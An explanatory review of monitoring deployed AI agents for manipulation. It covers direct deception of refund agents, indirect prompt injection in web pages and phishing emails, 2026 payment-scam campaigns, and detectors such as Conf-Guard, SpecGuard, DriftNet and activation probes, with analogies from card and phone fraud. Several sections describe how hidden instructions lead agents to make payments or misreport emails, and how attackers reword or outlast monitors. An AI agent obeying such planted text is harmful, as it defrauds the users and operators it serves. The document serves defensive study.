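# Detecting manipulation campaigns against deployed AI agents as attackers adapt

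## Agents, manipulation attempts and campaigns

A deployed agent is a large language model in live use that can act through tools such as email, payments or a web browser. Retailers use agents to answer customers and issue refunds, office workers use them to summarize an inbox, and programmers use them to find code. Much of what an agent reads comes from people whom neither its operator (the company that runs it) nor its user has reason to trust, and some of them write in order to make it misbehave. Operators therefore run monitors, which are programs that score whole conversations for signs of manipulation and raise an alert when a score is high enough. A monitor has to find a few hostile conversations among many ordinary ones, and attackers change their methods once the old methods stop working.

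*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks an agent's work into stages. A client program receives the user's request, looks up the available tools and passes the request and the list of tools to the model. The model may consult stored documents or its memory, and returns a plan of tool calls. The client runs the tools, puts their results into a new prompt and collects the model's final answer for the user. The middle stages can repeat many times. A session is one such conversation or task from start to end, including tool calls, and its trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results.

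Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) observe in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that many applications put the developer's instructions and other people's text into a single context, with no reliable boundary between them. This makes the prompt the weak point, because a model can follow instructions in text that it should treat only as data.

### Two routes

An attacker can manipulate an agent just by talking to it. Suppose a customer tells a retailer's support agent that a parcel never arrived and that someone agreed to a refund by phone yesterday. Both claims are false, but the message is polite and reads like an honest complaint, so only the delivery record and the call log would show the deception. In a March 2026 guide for security teams, Microsoft describes a cruder form, the direct prompt override, in which the user orders the system to ignore its rules.

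The other route, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection, is through content that the agent reads on someone else's behalf. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of a product-review page, and the page's author has hidden a claim at the end that the user has approved a tip. A tool can also return the planted text, for instance in the body of an email that the agent searched for. Users can trigger an injection without doing anything unsafe. In Microsoft's example, a finance analyst clicks a link to a news article, and the summarizing tool copies the full web address into its prompt, including a trailing instruction to make the summary negative.

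The routes differ in where a monitor can find evidence and whose account it is on. When a customer lies to the agent, the evidence is in the customer's own messages, and the same account may appear again. When an attacker plants text for the agent to read, the user is usually a victim and the evidence is in a tool result. A hundred affected sessions may then have nothing in common except the page they all opened.

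### Attempts, successes and campaigns

A manipulation attempt is an effort to make an agent act against its operator's or user's wishes, by talking to it or by planting text that it reads. It succeeds only if the agent does what the attacker wanted. A campaign is many attempts by one attacker or several working together, spread over sessions or accounts.

Published reports mostly describe attempts. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 study by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a page that advertised military glasses and contained 24 separate injections, all meant to get a scam past an AI system that reviews advertisements. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed reviewer. It graded severity, up to "critical", by what attackers intended, because it had little information about which techniques succeed.

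A manipulation attempt can fail before it reaches the model. Arntz (2026) points out in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* that whether a model receives hidden text in an email depends on how the tool extracts the message. The format in which a model receives a web page also affects whether an injection works. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models processed pages with injections. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure.

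An operator might use a monitor to detect successful manipulations, attempts or campaigns, which differ in difficulty. A monitor for successes can focus on what the agent did, such as issuing a refund or deleting a file. A monitor for attempts has to recognize hostile text even when it had no effect. Catching a few of a campaign's sessions may be enough to expose it, if someone can trace the others from them.

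### Campaigns seen in 2026

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which drew press attention in early July, documents two campaigns that planted text in web pages. The first used a page posing as documentation for a Python software library. The attackers filled the page with search terms so that agents looking for the library would find it, and they hid instructions off-screen and in metadata meant for search engines. In the hidden text, they presented a $3 developer licence as the fix for an error message, and the site accepted cards or about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. In the second campaign, the attackers imitated DeBank, a tool for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to instruct models to rank the fake site first.

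Zscaler then built an agent with browsing and payment tools and no spending limit, and tested it on the first site with 26 language models, in a sandbox where no real money could move. Four models paid, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Google's Gemini family. On the DeBank imitation, two of the 26 classified the fake site as genuine, but neither did when the real site was available for comparison.

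Zscaler reports no payments by AI agents outside its own tests. The attacker's wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page asked for, and Zscaler thinks these may come from earlier attacks. Even a payment of the requested amount could have come from a person, because the page offered the same licence to human programmers. Yet the AI-generated summary of *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, states that the campaigns caused unauthorized payments and financial losses. Mascellino's news report, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026), correctly places the payments in Zscaler's tests. Zscaler may have encouraged the mistake by claiming in its conclusion that the sandbox results showed "measurable real-world impact".

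The payment scam involved more than one site. Zscaler found ten code repositories under one name on GitHub, each linked to a site of this kind. One of those sites, runners-daily-blog, was among the sixteen addresses listed at the end of Unit 42's study in March. Four months later, the shared repository name linked it to nine others.

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in October the email-security company Barracuda described phishing emails aimed at both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The recipient got a password-locked attachment with the password in the message, a combination that conventional mail filters can miss. Hidden text could make the assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent when summarizing the inbox. The sender's and recipient's addresses were the same, on a public-sector domain, which helped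 the message get through filters that judge a sender's reputation. Barracuda also described an invoice email that contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. The article describes what the hidden text could do but does not name any assistant that complied.

### What the sightings leave open

None of this gives the frequency of attacks on agents. Barracuda did not say how widespread its campaign was, and Zscaler counted sites.

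Khodayari and colleagues come closest to measuring a rate. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 telltale phrases. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Many were not attacks in the ordinary sense. In their full collection of 15,387 injections, which also drew on two other sources, 4,093 were meant to protect content or personal data from automated reuse, 3,096 to expose bots, and only 13 to extract secrets.

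The rate of eight in a million does not give an agent's chance of meeting an injection, because agents do not open pages at random. The payment scammers had worked on their search ranking for this reason. A single planted page becomes an attempt in every session that reads it, which may be thousands or none. A search for known phrases also misses attacks worded differently. The mix of attacks depends heavily on the data source. Data destruction made up 14.2% of the intents in Unit 42's detections, whereas Khodayari and colleagues put 157 injections, about 1% of theirs, in the nearest category, command injection.

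Trends are also hard to measure. Google ran a similar search over several editions of the same archive and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It published no counts, so the rise could have been from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns that spring, although Forcepoint took templates shared across several domains as a sign of organized tooling. By the summer, sellers on closed criminal forums were advertising tools and services for indirect injection, according to Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*. These advertisements are evidence of supply and of sellers who expect buyers, but they do not show how many attacks occurred.

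All of these sources concern planted text. A customer who lies to a refund agent leaves nothing on the public web, and only the operator has a record of the conversation. There is therefore no comparable outside count of direct manipulation attempts.

### Measures

A monitor scores each session and flags those that reach a threshold chosen by the operator. Someone who later knew the truth about every session could sort them into four boxes. The numbers here are invented.

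| | Attacks | Harmless sessions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all sessions that are attacks, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, here 80 of 278, or about 29%. The people who read alerts notice precision, which drops as attacks become rarer if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

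Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless session. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless sessions score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. Because the AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that no operator could use in practice, a monitor with a high AUROC can still have poor precision in use.

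All of these figures depend on which sessions are counted as attacks. If an agent reads a planted instruction and ignores it, the session counts as an attack when the monitor is meant to detect attempts, but as harmless when it is meant to detect only successes. Two companies could therefore run the same software on the same traffic and report different recall.

### From session to retraining

In the false refund example, the client program records the trace, which consists of the customer's messages, the agent's look-up of the order, and the refund it issued. Zhang and colleagues want operators to log much more than the conversation, including where each retrieved document came from and whether a tool returned instructions instead of data. Microsoft also argues for logging, because manipulation through ordinary language can leave "no obvious trace".

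The monitor gives the trace a score, and a score above the threshold raises an alert. An alert raised while the session is still running can hold back the refund, but if the monitor scores traces overnight, the money has already gone and the alert helps only with the next case. An analyst reviews the alert by comparing the conversation with other records, such as the delivery status or the files that the agent opened. The analyst's verdict, attack or harmless, becomes the session's label. The operator periodically retrains the monitor on the labels collected since the last round and deploys the new version, perhaps with a new threshold.

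Label delay is the time between an event and reliable knowledge of whether it was an attack (the fraud literature calls it verification latency). Traffic may change during that time, for example when a new product brings new questions or a holiday brings more refund claims. This change is called drift, or adversarial drift when it comes from attackers changing their methods to avoid being caught. Because of the label delay, a retrained monitor always learns from somewhat old attacks. It also learns mainly from sessions that an earlier version flagged, since people rarely review the rest.

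Banks have worked under these conditions for decades with payment cards. They score enormous numbers of transactions, very few of them fraudulent, and thieves react to whatever the bank blocks. Banks often learn of a fraud only weeks later, when a cardholder reads a statement. Lenders face a slower version of the problem with behavioural scores, which are regularly updated estimates of risk based on how existing customers use their accounts. Both have had time to measure how a model's performance changes as it ages, but nobody has yet had that time with agents. Card fraud and agent manipulation already overlap in the payment scam. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the attackers may have kept their prices between $1 and $5 to stay below fraud alerts and typical agents' spending limits. The comparison is weaker for the data itself, because a card transaction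 has a fixed set of fields, while a session is free text that an attacker can reword with almost no effort. It is weaker still for labels, since a cardholder can dispute a wrong charge and agents have no equivalent procedure.

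## How a single conversation is scored

The simplest monitor scores each message by itself and flags any that looks hostile. An attacker can avoid it by spreading the attack over several messages. Suppose a customer asks a retailer's agent what happens when a parcel never arrives, and the agent explains that a supervisor can approve a refund. The customer then sends an order number, and in a third message thanks the agent for confirming the supervisor's approval and asks for the refund. The monitor might score these messages 0.05, 0.05 and 0.3, all below a threshold of 0.5. To find the deception, the monitor would have to compare the last message with the rest of the trace, which contains no approval.

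*Inside Conversation Defense* (Luque Pérez, 2026) reports similar attacks on a payments agent from Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer calls. Parloa's testers got past the agent's protections by posing as supervisors, or by adding fake agent replies to their own messages to make it look as if an identity check had taken place. Filters that checked one message at a time did not block these attacks.

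Most published research on multi-message attacks concerns jailbreaks, in which a user leads a model to produce content its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for a crime. A monitor can often recognize a jailbreak from the content of the model's reply. Fraud against an agent is harder to spot this way, because the agent may write the same words whether the refund it approves is legitimate or fraudulent.

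### Checking the whole conversation

Parloa added a second language model that checks the full conversation at every turn (one user message and its reply). Software first marks each entry as trusted if it came from the system and untrusted if it came from the caller, so the second model can compare the caller's claims with the trusted record. The marked format raised detection of role-switching attacks by 11.6 percentage points compared with unmarked JSON, a standard data format.

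On 1,803 test conversations, the monitor had a recall of 91.2% and wrongly flagged 4.7% of legitimate callers. Role switching was still its weakest category, at 88.8%. The attacks it missed tended to come from callers who claimed in ordinary speech that the system had already done something, like the customer in the refund example. Precision was 97.4%, but combined with the recall and false positive rate, this implies that about two thirds of the test conversations were attacks. Precision would be far lower in traffic where attacks are rare.

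The second model typically takes 284 milliseconds to return a verdict and runs alongside the agent's own model, which takes one to three seconds, so callers rarely wait for it. Parloa also replaced raw tool results with short summaries, such as a note that the agent had called a verification tool. This shortened the input by roughly 40% and gave attackers less to imitate, but it also prevents the monitor from finding instructions planted in a tool result.

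Rechecking the whole conversation at every turn takes a lot of computation when conversations are long. In a standard transformer, the type of network behind current language models, every token (a word or part of a word) interacts with every other, so the number of interactions rises with the square of the length. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, calculate that 24 turns of 256 tokens produce about 37.7 million interactions in each layer of the network. Their classifier, built at Zscaler, processes each turn separately, which requires one twenty-fourth as many interactions. A smaller network then relates the summaries of the turns to one another and can also use individual words from the turns.

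On 14,038 conversations, this classifier had a recall of 92.1% and a precision of 95.9%, with half the false-positive rate of Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest alternative in the comparison. But it keeps only the latest 24 turns, so an attacker could set up the manipulation early and continue once those turns have dropped out.

### A running score with a stopping rule

Operators usually choose a threshold by trying it on past data, which gives no assurance about the next attack. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) presents a way to choose it that comes with a guarantee.

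Conf-Guard computes a score after every turn. In the paper's notation a low score means danger, but the sign is reversed here so that a high score means danger. The first time the score is at or above the threshold, Conf-Guard ends the conversation and withholds the reply the model has just written.

To calibrate the threshold, an operator needs a set of past attacks, each labeled with the turn where the model gave its first harmful reply. For each attack, the operator takes the highest score up to and including that turn. Any threshold at or below this value would have stopped the attack in time. If there are n past attacks and the operator wants to stop a share γ of future ones, they pick the highest threshold that would have stopped at least (n + 1)γ of the past attacks in time.

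Suppose there are nine past attacks and the target is 80%. Since (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, the threshold must stop eight of the nine. If the nine attacks' highest scores were 0.95, 0.90, 0.88, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.20, the threshold is 0.55. The highest score of a tenth attack from the same source is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. Conf-Guard stops that attack in time if its score ranks in the top eight, so the chance of stopping it is 8 in 10, which matches the target.

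Conf-Guard therefore guarantees a probability of at least γ that it will stop the next attack before the user sees a harmful reply. This guarantee holds for any scoring method, however crude, as long as the operator did not use the calibration attacks to build it. The probability is an average over all attacks, so a threshold with a 90% guarantee could still miss every attack of a kind that makes up 5% of the total. The guarantee also does not limit false alerts, since a threshold that ends every conversation immediately would satisfy it.

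The number of harmless conversations Conf-Guard halts depends on the score. Zhang and colleagues combined existing jailbreak classifiers with a measure of how far a turn lies from a collection of harmless ones, an idea that other detectors use on its own. The distance measure and most of the classifiers use only the latest turn. With such scores, Conf-Guard can catch a slow jailbreak when the harmful reply appears, but it would be little help against the refund fraud, where the last reply looks normal.

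For the evaluation, one language model attacked another with 13 known strategies on ten topics. Zhang and colleagues also used jailbreak prompts from human testers, with a model supplying the replies. In half of the test sets they told the target model to put compliance ahead of safety, so that success depended mainly on the monitor. On those sets, they compared missed attacks at thresholds that halted 5% of harmless conversations:

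| Source of attacks | Missed by Conf-Guard | Missed by the best existing classifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT models | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| Gemini models | 12.5% | 13.0% |
| Human testers | 47.2% | 56.2% |

The guarantee weakens in the same way. At 5% false refusals, γ could be 97% for attacks by GPT models but only 44.5% for attacks by people. An operator who wanted a stronger guarantee against human attackers would have to halt more harmless conversations. Calibration needs little data, since the results with 60 attacks were close to those with 416.

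### Rules checked against the dialogue

Engineers who verify robots and self-driving cars often write down forbidden sequences of events and check the machine's log against them. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to conversations. Its program uses 52 text matchers to find signs such as a dangerous subject, a request for steps or a piece of code. From these it derives up to 15 yes-or-no facts about each turn: two about the history of the conversation, six about the user's message and seven about the reply. Ten rules define forbidden combinations of these facts, four within a single turn and six across two consecutive turns.

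One of the rules, slightly simplified, is:

F(harmful objective ∧ X(request to continue ∧ substantive help))

F means "at some point", X means "in the next turn" and ∧ means "and". The rule matches if the user states a harmful objective and, in the next turn, asks the model to continue and gets substantive help. A reply counts as substantive help only if it has real content, includes at least one kind of useful detail, such as steps or a specific method, and does not amount to a refusal.

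The program converts this rule into a machine with three states. The machine starts as waiting and moves to pending when the user expresses a harmful objective. If the next turn completes the pattern, it moves to violation and stays there. Otherwise it returns to waiting, or stays pending if the user has expressed a harmful objective again. The output is a verdict with the rule, turns and passages that triggered it, so an analyst can check the reason for an alert.

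Li and colleagues tested the rules on 10,075 dialogues from three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Recall | False-positive rate | Extra attacks found by the two-turn rules | Extra false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% | 2.8% | 25 | 1 |
| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% | 10.7% | 172 | 14 |
| SafeMTData, English | 90.7% | 3.6% | 184 | 5 |

The last two columns are good evidence that reasoning across turns helps, because the program used the same extracted facts with and without the two-turn rules. None of the four rival monitors in the paper exceeded 63% recall on any benchmark, but that comparison is less fair because each model received one turn at a time without the history.

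SpecGuard takes about 14 milliseconds per turn on an ordinary Apple processor with no graphics card. Its weakness is the step that turns language into facts, because an attacker can look for wording that the matchers do not cover. Li and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the rules could help people evade them, but argue that defenders can revise the rules as attacks change. None of the ten rules would match the refund fraud, because they all require a harmful reply. An operator could write one that does, such as a rule that matches when a customer claims approval and gets a refund but the record contains no approval.

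### Classifying a sequence of tool calls

When an attack comes through planted text, a monitor has to look at the tool results and at what the agent does next. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) trains a classifier on this sequence. For each step in a trace, the classifier receives the tool's name, the agent's stated reasoning, the call's arguments and the result. It also receives the user's contact list, because forwarding a document may be routine if it goes to a colleague but theft if it goes to a stranger.

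An existing language encoder, left unchanged during training, turns the text of each step into a list of numbers. DriftNet adds four features that describe whether the action involves someone outside the user's known contacts. A small transformer with fewer than two million adjustable parameters then processes all the steps together and produces a verdict on the whole trace and a label for each step: benign, injection point (where the planted text came in), hijacked (serving the attacker) or failed injection (planted text that the agent ignored). An operator can use the labels to tell attempts from successes and to see which actions to reverse.

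The training and test data came from AgentDrift, the same two researchers' benchmark of 12,536 traces and 71,024 labelled steps. No task template appeared in both training and test data. DriftNet found the exact injection point in 98.7% of attacked traces and raised no alert on any of 218 traces in which the agent resisted the attack. It flagged 2.9% of harmless traces that were designed to look suspicious. It caught 93.2% of attacks in which the agent behaved normally for a while before obeying the planted text, compared with 17.1% for a simpler classifier that relied on surface features.

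These scores are probably higher than a real operator could expect. A single generator produced all the traces, which have only three to eleven steps. Looking up details of the invented users' worlds was enough to tell compromised traces from the rest with 86% accuracy. DriftNet's text encoding can exploit this regularity, though its four contact features cannot. The data also made some attacks impossible to detect. In nine of the twelve that DriftNet missed, the supposed injection contained no readable instruction.

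### Reading the model's activations

A monitor can also use activations, the numbers that the agent's own model computes while it processes text. The model has already largely interpreted the conversation, so a very small classifier, called a probe, may be enough to produce a warning. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built such a probe for Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. The probe is designed to detect users who want help with hacking, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well probes detect attempts to trick an agent.

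At every token, the probe takes 5,120 numbers from one layer of Beam and compresses them to 64. A recurrent network uses these to update its 128-number state, a running summary of the conversation so far, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The probe has about 350,000 parameters.

Alfano and colleagues divided each session into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and had a language model label them as harmful or harmless. More than a million labelled chunks went into training, from automated attacks, real deployments and outside suppliers. The test set had 6,282 traces. The researchers chose thresholds that flagged at most 5% of harmless traces in a separate validation set, then compared the probe with general-purpose language models that scored the text of each chunk. The strongest of these at this setting was Kimi K3:

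| | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks flagged | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful traces flagged | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless traces flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The large gap in the first row is for locating harm within a session. The two monitors were almost equal at deciding whether to flag the session at all. The probe's advantage on whole traces grew when the researchers allowed only 1% of harmless validation traces to be flagged. It then caught 80.2% of harmful traces, compared with 64.9% for Kimi K3 and 73.3% for GLM-5.3 Flash, the best text monitor at that setting.

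The comparison also favours the probe because its training labels came from the same procedure as the test labels, while the text monitors had only a written policy. On isolated requests from another benchmark, the text monitors outperformed the probe at low false-positive rates.

The probe adds little computing overhead. With 64 simultaneous users and an extra graphics processor for the probe, Beam's output fell by 0.6%. When the probe shared a processor with the model, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The main restriction is that only the model's provider can run a probe of this kind, because a company that rents a closed model over the internet does not receive its activations.

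### Long sessions

Conf-Guard and the probe both flag a session as soon as one score is high enough, which amounts to using the session's highest score so far. Every additional harmless turn is therefore another chance for a false alert. If each turn had an independent 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold by accident, a monitor would flag 1% of harmless sessions with ten turns, 9.5% of those with a hundred and 63% of those with a thousand. SpecGuard's violation state is also permanent, and its test dialogues averaged about five turns, so its false-positive rates may not apply to longer dialogues.

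In traces with no harmful content, the probe flagged 0.8% of chunks but 5.4% of traces. The published figures imply about 13 scored chunks per harmless trace, so if errors were independent, up to 10% of these traces could have been flagged. The actual rate was lower partly because false alerts tend to fall in the same traces.

Alfano and colleagues also ran the probe on 3,217 harmless sessions between programmers and coding agents, some as long as a million tokens. At the 5% setting, it flagged 18 sessions, or 0.56%. This rate is much lower than in the main test set, presumably because ordinary programming looks less like an attack than the security work in that set does. Among sessions longer than 128,000 tokens, the probe raised fewer false alerts than two alternative probe designs. However, 18 alerts spread over six length groups are too few to measure precisely how fast the probe's false-positive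 rate rises with length. Text monitors flagged 0% to 0.09% of the sessions, but they scored each session as a whole, whereas the probe had to give a verdict at every token.

In the automated attacks, every monitor also became worse at separating harmful from harmless chunks as the preceding text grew longer, though the probe remained the best throughout. Only 29 traces reached 128,000 tokens of preceding text. Long sessions also differ from short ones in content, so length may not be the only cause.

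Conversation length can also distort an evaluation. In *PsychoPass*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) generated 7,525 jailbreak attempts and treated each conversation as a path, where each message is a point placed according to its wording or meaning. They used the shape of the path to predict whether the attempt would succeed, and reached an AUROC of 0.991. Almost all of that performance came from conversation length. Successful attacks stopped after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones continued to the limit of eight. Removing the number of turns from the data made no difference, because the total length of the path carried the same information.

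When Ozmen and Majumdar restricted the test to the first six turns of 2,926 conversations, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. Every conversation in the study was an attack, so neither figure measures how well a monitor separates attacks from harmless sessions. The same error could easily occur in a test that includes both. If the attacks are longer, a monitor that takes the highest score in each conversation has more chances to flag them, and its results will look better than they should. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results both with and without equalizing conversation lengths.

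### When new attacks differ from the calibration set

Conf-Guard's guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration attacks and the next attack are equally probable in any order. In the example with nine past attacks, this assumption makes the tenth equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If new attacks tend to score lower than the old ones, more than two in ten will fall below the threshold, and the guarantee no longer applies.

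Zhang and colleagues argue that people often overestimate how strong the assumption is. It applies to whole conversations, so an attacker can change tactics between turns without violating it. They say a developer could satisfy it by picking attackers at random from a fixed pool and asking each to do their best to jailbreak the model. A company could approximate this by hiring randomly chosen teams of testers.

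This defence covers attackers who adapt within a conversation, but not those who learn between conversations. The hired testers in this procedure attack only the model, whereas later attackers face the model and the monitor together. When Conf-Guard halts a session, the attacker learns that something in it was suspicious and can try different wording in a new session, which the monitor scores independently. If an attacker finds a version after twenty attempts that scores 0.50, below the threshold of 0.55, everyone who copies it will also get through. Real attackers drop what fails and repeat what works, so most of their attacks will eventually score below the threshold, even if the first ones looked exactly like the calibration set.

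To test a milder change, Zhang and colleagues calibrated Conf-Guard on ten attack strategies and ran it on three others. It still met its target in most cases but fell short in some, such as when the score came from a small classifier called LlamaPromptGuard-2. The three strategies were already public, and nobody had designed them to defeat Conf-Guard. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that new jailbreak techniques appear constantly, and they leave corrections for such changes to future work.

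The probe has no formal guarantee, and its most impressive result comes from a test in which the attacker received no feedback from it. Gray Swan, a security-testing company, ran an automated attacker that had adapted to Beam's existing safeguards. Of its 15,507 attempts, 8.27% succeeded. When Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attempts, the probe flagged most of them, leaving 0.56% of all attempts both successful and unflagged. For 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours the attacker tried to produce, at least one successful attack went unflagged, and a real attacker who found such an attack could reuse it.

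## Scoring departures from normal behaviour

DriftNet, Zscaler's classifier and the Beam probe all learned from labelled attacks, so they are best at recognizing attacks that resemble those examples. *Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) describes the same limit for fraud, where a classifier trained on past cases can only find kinds of fraud that have happened before. An anomaly detector instead learns what normal activity looks like, without examples of attacks, and gives a high score to activity that departs from that.

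Scoring departures from normal behaviour might catch a previously unknown attack, but only if attacks look unusual in the features the detector measures, and enough unusual sessions are attacks to justify reviewing them. The first condition fails when a customer politely lies about a missing parcel, because the session looks like hundreds of honest complaints. Honest customers can also behave unusually, for example by returning forty chairs after a cancelled wedding, and if too many flagged sessions are like this, the second condition fails.

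Bolton and Hand treat a high score as a reason to investigate, because statistics alone can seldom establish fraud. In *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis*, Weston, Adams and colleagues (2007) expect anomaly detectors to raise more false alerts than classifiers trained on past fraud, but to have a chance of keeping up when fraud changes. Many systems combine the two approaches, using past fraud to choose what to measure and each customer's history to define what is normal.

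### Behavioural scores in lending

Lenders estimate an applicant's risk with a credit score, based mostly on the application form and credit-bureau records. Once the person has an account to observe, lenders use a behavioural score instead. *A survey of credit and behavioural scoring* (Thomas, 2000) describes both as techniques that help organizations decide whether to grant credit.

A behavioural score is typically based on an account's balance, how close it is to the credit limit, the size of recent payments and any missed payments. To build the score, a lender picks a past date, summarizes each account's history over the preceding year or so, and checks which customers had fallen seriously behind by a later date, often twelve months on. The lender then fits a statistical model to identify which histories tended to precede trouble, and applies it to current customers to estimate their chance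 of default over the next year.

Lenders have traditionally updated these scores once a month. Fair Isaac (2007), a company that sells credit scores, compared a monthly score with one recalculated after every transaction. About 89% of transactions changed the score by less than 10 points. Fair Isaac wanted the score to move enough to justify updating it so often, but not so much that it became unstable. An operator who updates a customer's risk score after every conversation with an agent would have to find a similar balance.

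A lender's behavioural score is a classifier, because it learns from known defaults, but it also uses the account's own past. An operator of an AI agent could do the same by scoring a refund request together with the customer's earlier orders, refunds and conversations, instead of scoring each session in isolation. This would help less with the many people who have no account or opened one that morning. An attacker may also build up a reassuring history first, which most borrowers who default had no reason to do because they did not plan to default.

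### Profiles of single accounts

In the 1990s, thieves in New York cloned mobile phones by intercepting a phone's identification numbers and programming them into another handset, so that the victim was billed for the thieves' calls. Fawcett and Provost (1997), in *Adaptive Fraud Detection*, built a detector from four months of call records at the phone company NYNEX. Classifying calls one at a time worked poorly, because honest subscribers sometimes make unusual calls and what counts as unusual differs between subscribers.

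They illustrate the second problem with an imaginary case. Half of a company's subscribers live in New York and half in Los Angeles, and thieves always use a cloned phone in the other city. The city where a call originated doesn't help find fraud in the combined records, because both cities have the same proportion of fraudulent calls. But comparing that city with the subscriber's own call history reveals the fraud immediately.

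The fraud-detection system DC-1 first compares the fraudulent and legitimate calls within each defrauded account and generates rules that separate them. One rule might be that calls made from the Bronx at night are fraudulent. Many rules fit only one account, so DC-1 looks for those that recur across accounts. It found 3,630 rules that applied to at least two accounts and kept 99.

DC-1 then turns each rule into two measures of how far an account departs from its normal behaviour, which it learns from thirty days without fraud. The simpler measure is 1 if the day's number of matching calls exceeds the highest daily count in those thirty days, and 0 otherwise. The other is the number of standard deviations by which airtime exceeds the account's average. If a subscriber averages five minutes a night from the Bronx with a standard deviation of two, a night with 15 minutes scores (15 − 5)/2 =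 5. A night with three minutes scores 0 because it is below the average.

This produced 198 measures, and a selection procedure kept eleven. A linear model trained on labelled days set the weight of each remaining measure and the total needed to trigger an alert.

Fawcett and Provost tested DC-1 on sets of 5,000 account-days (one account's calls on one day), a fifth of which contained fraud. They assumed that a false alert cost $5 of an analyst's time and that undetected fraud cost 40 cents a minute:

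| Method | Accuracy | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Never raise an alert | 80% | $18,111 |
| Look for overlapping calls and impossible journeys | 82% | $17,578 |
| Look for unusually high usage | 88% | $6,938 |
| Combine thirteen hand-built methods | 90% | $6,557 |
| DC-1 | 92% | $5,403 |

The accuracies are less impressive than they look, because a system that did nothing would be right 80% of the time. DC-1's costs were about 18% lower than those of the hand-built methods, although both varied by roughly $500 between test runs. The second row shows a weakness of rules that look for impossible events. Two simultaneous calls from one account are excellent evidence of cloning, but most days with fraud had no such calls.

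DC-1's measures and weights are based on past fraud, so it could catch a new kind of fraud only if that fraud happened to disturb one of the eleven measures.

### Breaks, peers and running totals

A profile can also describe how activity accumulates. Bolton and Hand report that individual cardholders' total spending rises over time in a nearly straight line, so a sudden jump or a steeper slope is worth investigating. Some people keep one card for petrol and another for groceries, and for them an unusual type of purchase can be a warning even when the amount is small. Honest customers' habits change too, though usually more slowly, so a profile becomes inaccurate if nobody updates it.

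When an account has no history, a bank can compare it with new accounts in general. According to Bolton and Hand, people tend to use their first credit card cautiously at the start, so using a new card in many different places right away is suspicious.

Some departures from normal behaviour have an innocent cause that affects many customers at once. Suppose a cardholder normally spends £200 a week, with a standard deviation of £50, and spends £400 in the week before Christmas. That is four standard deviations above the cardholder's own average. But if similar customers averaged £380 that week, with a standard deviation of £80, it is only a quarter of a standard deviation above theirs. Weston and colleagues call these similar customers a peer group.

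To find an account's peers, they described its activity in any period by three numbers: the average amount spent, the number of transactions, and how widely the transactions were spread across 16 groups of merchants and cash machines. They divided the account's history into eight segments, which gave 24 numbers, and looked for other accounts with similar values. Every midnight they then compared the account's past seven days with those of its 100 closest peers that had been active in that week. The score is the Mahalanobis distance,

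√((y − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − μ)),

where y holds the account's three numbers, μ the peers' averages, and C describes how much the peers' numbers vary and how they vary together. With only one number, this reduces to the distance from the average in standard deviations, as in the Christmas example.

Fraudulent accounts in a peer group can distort the comparison, because a few very unusual accounts inflate C so much that another one no longer stands out. To limit this, Weston and colleagues tried keeping only the 75% of accounts in each group that were closest to their own peers that day.

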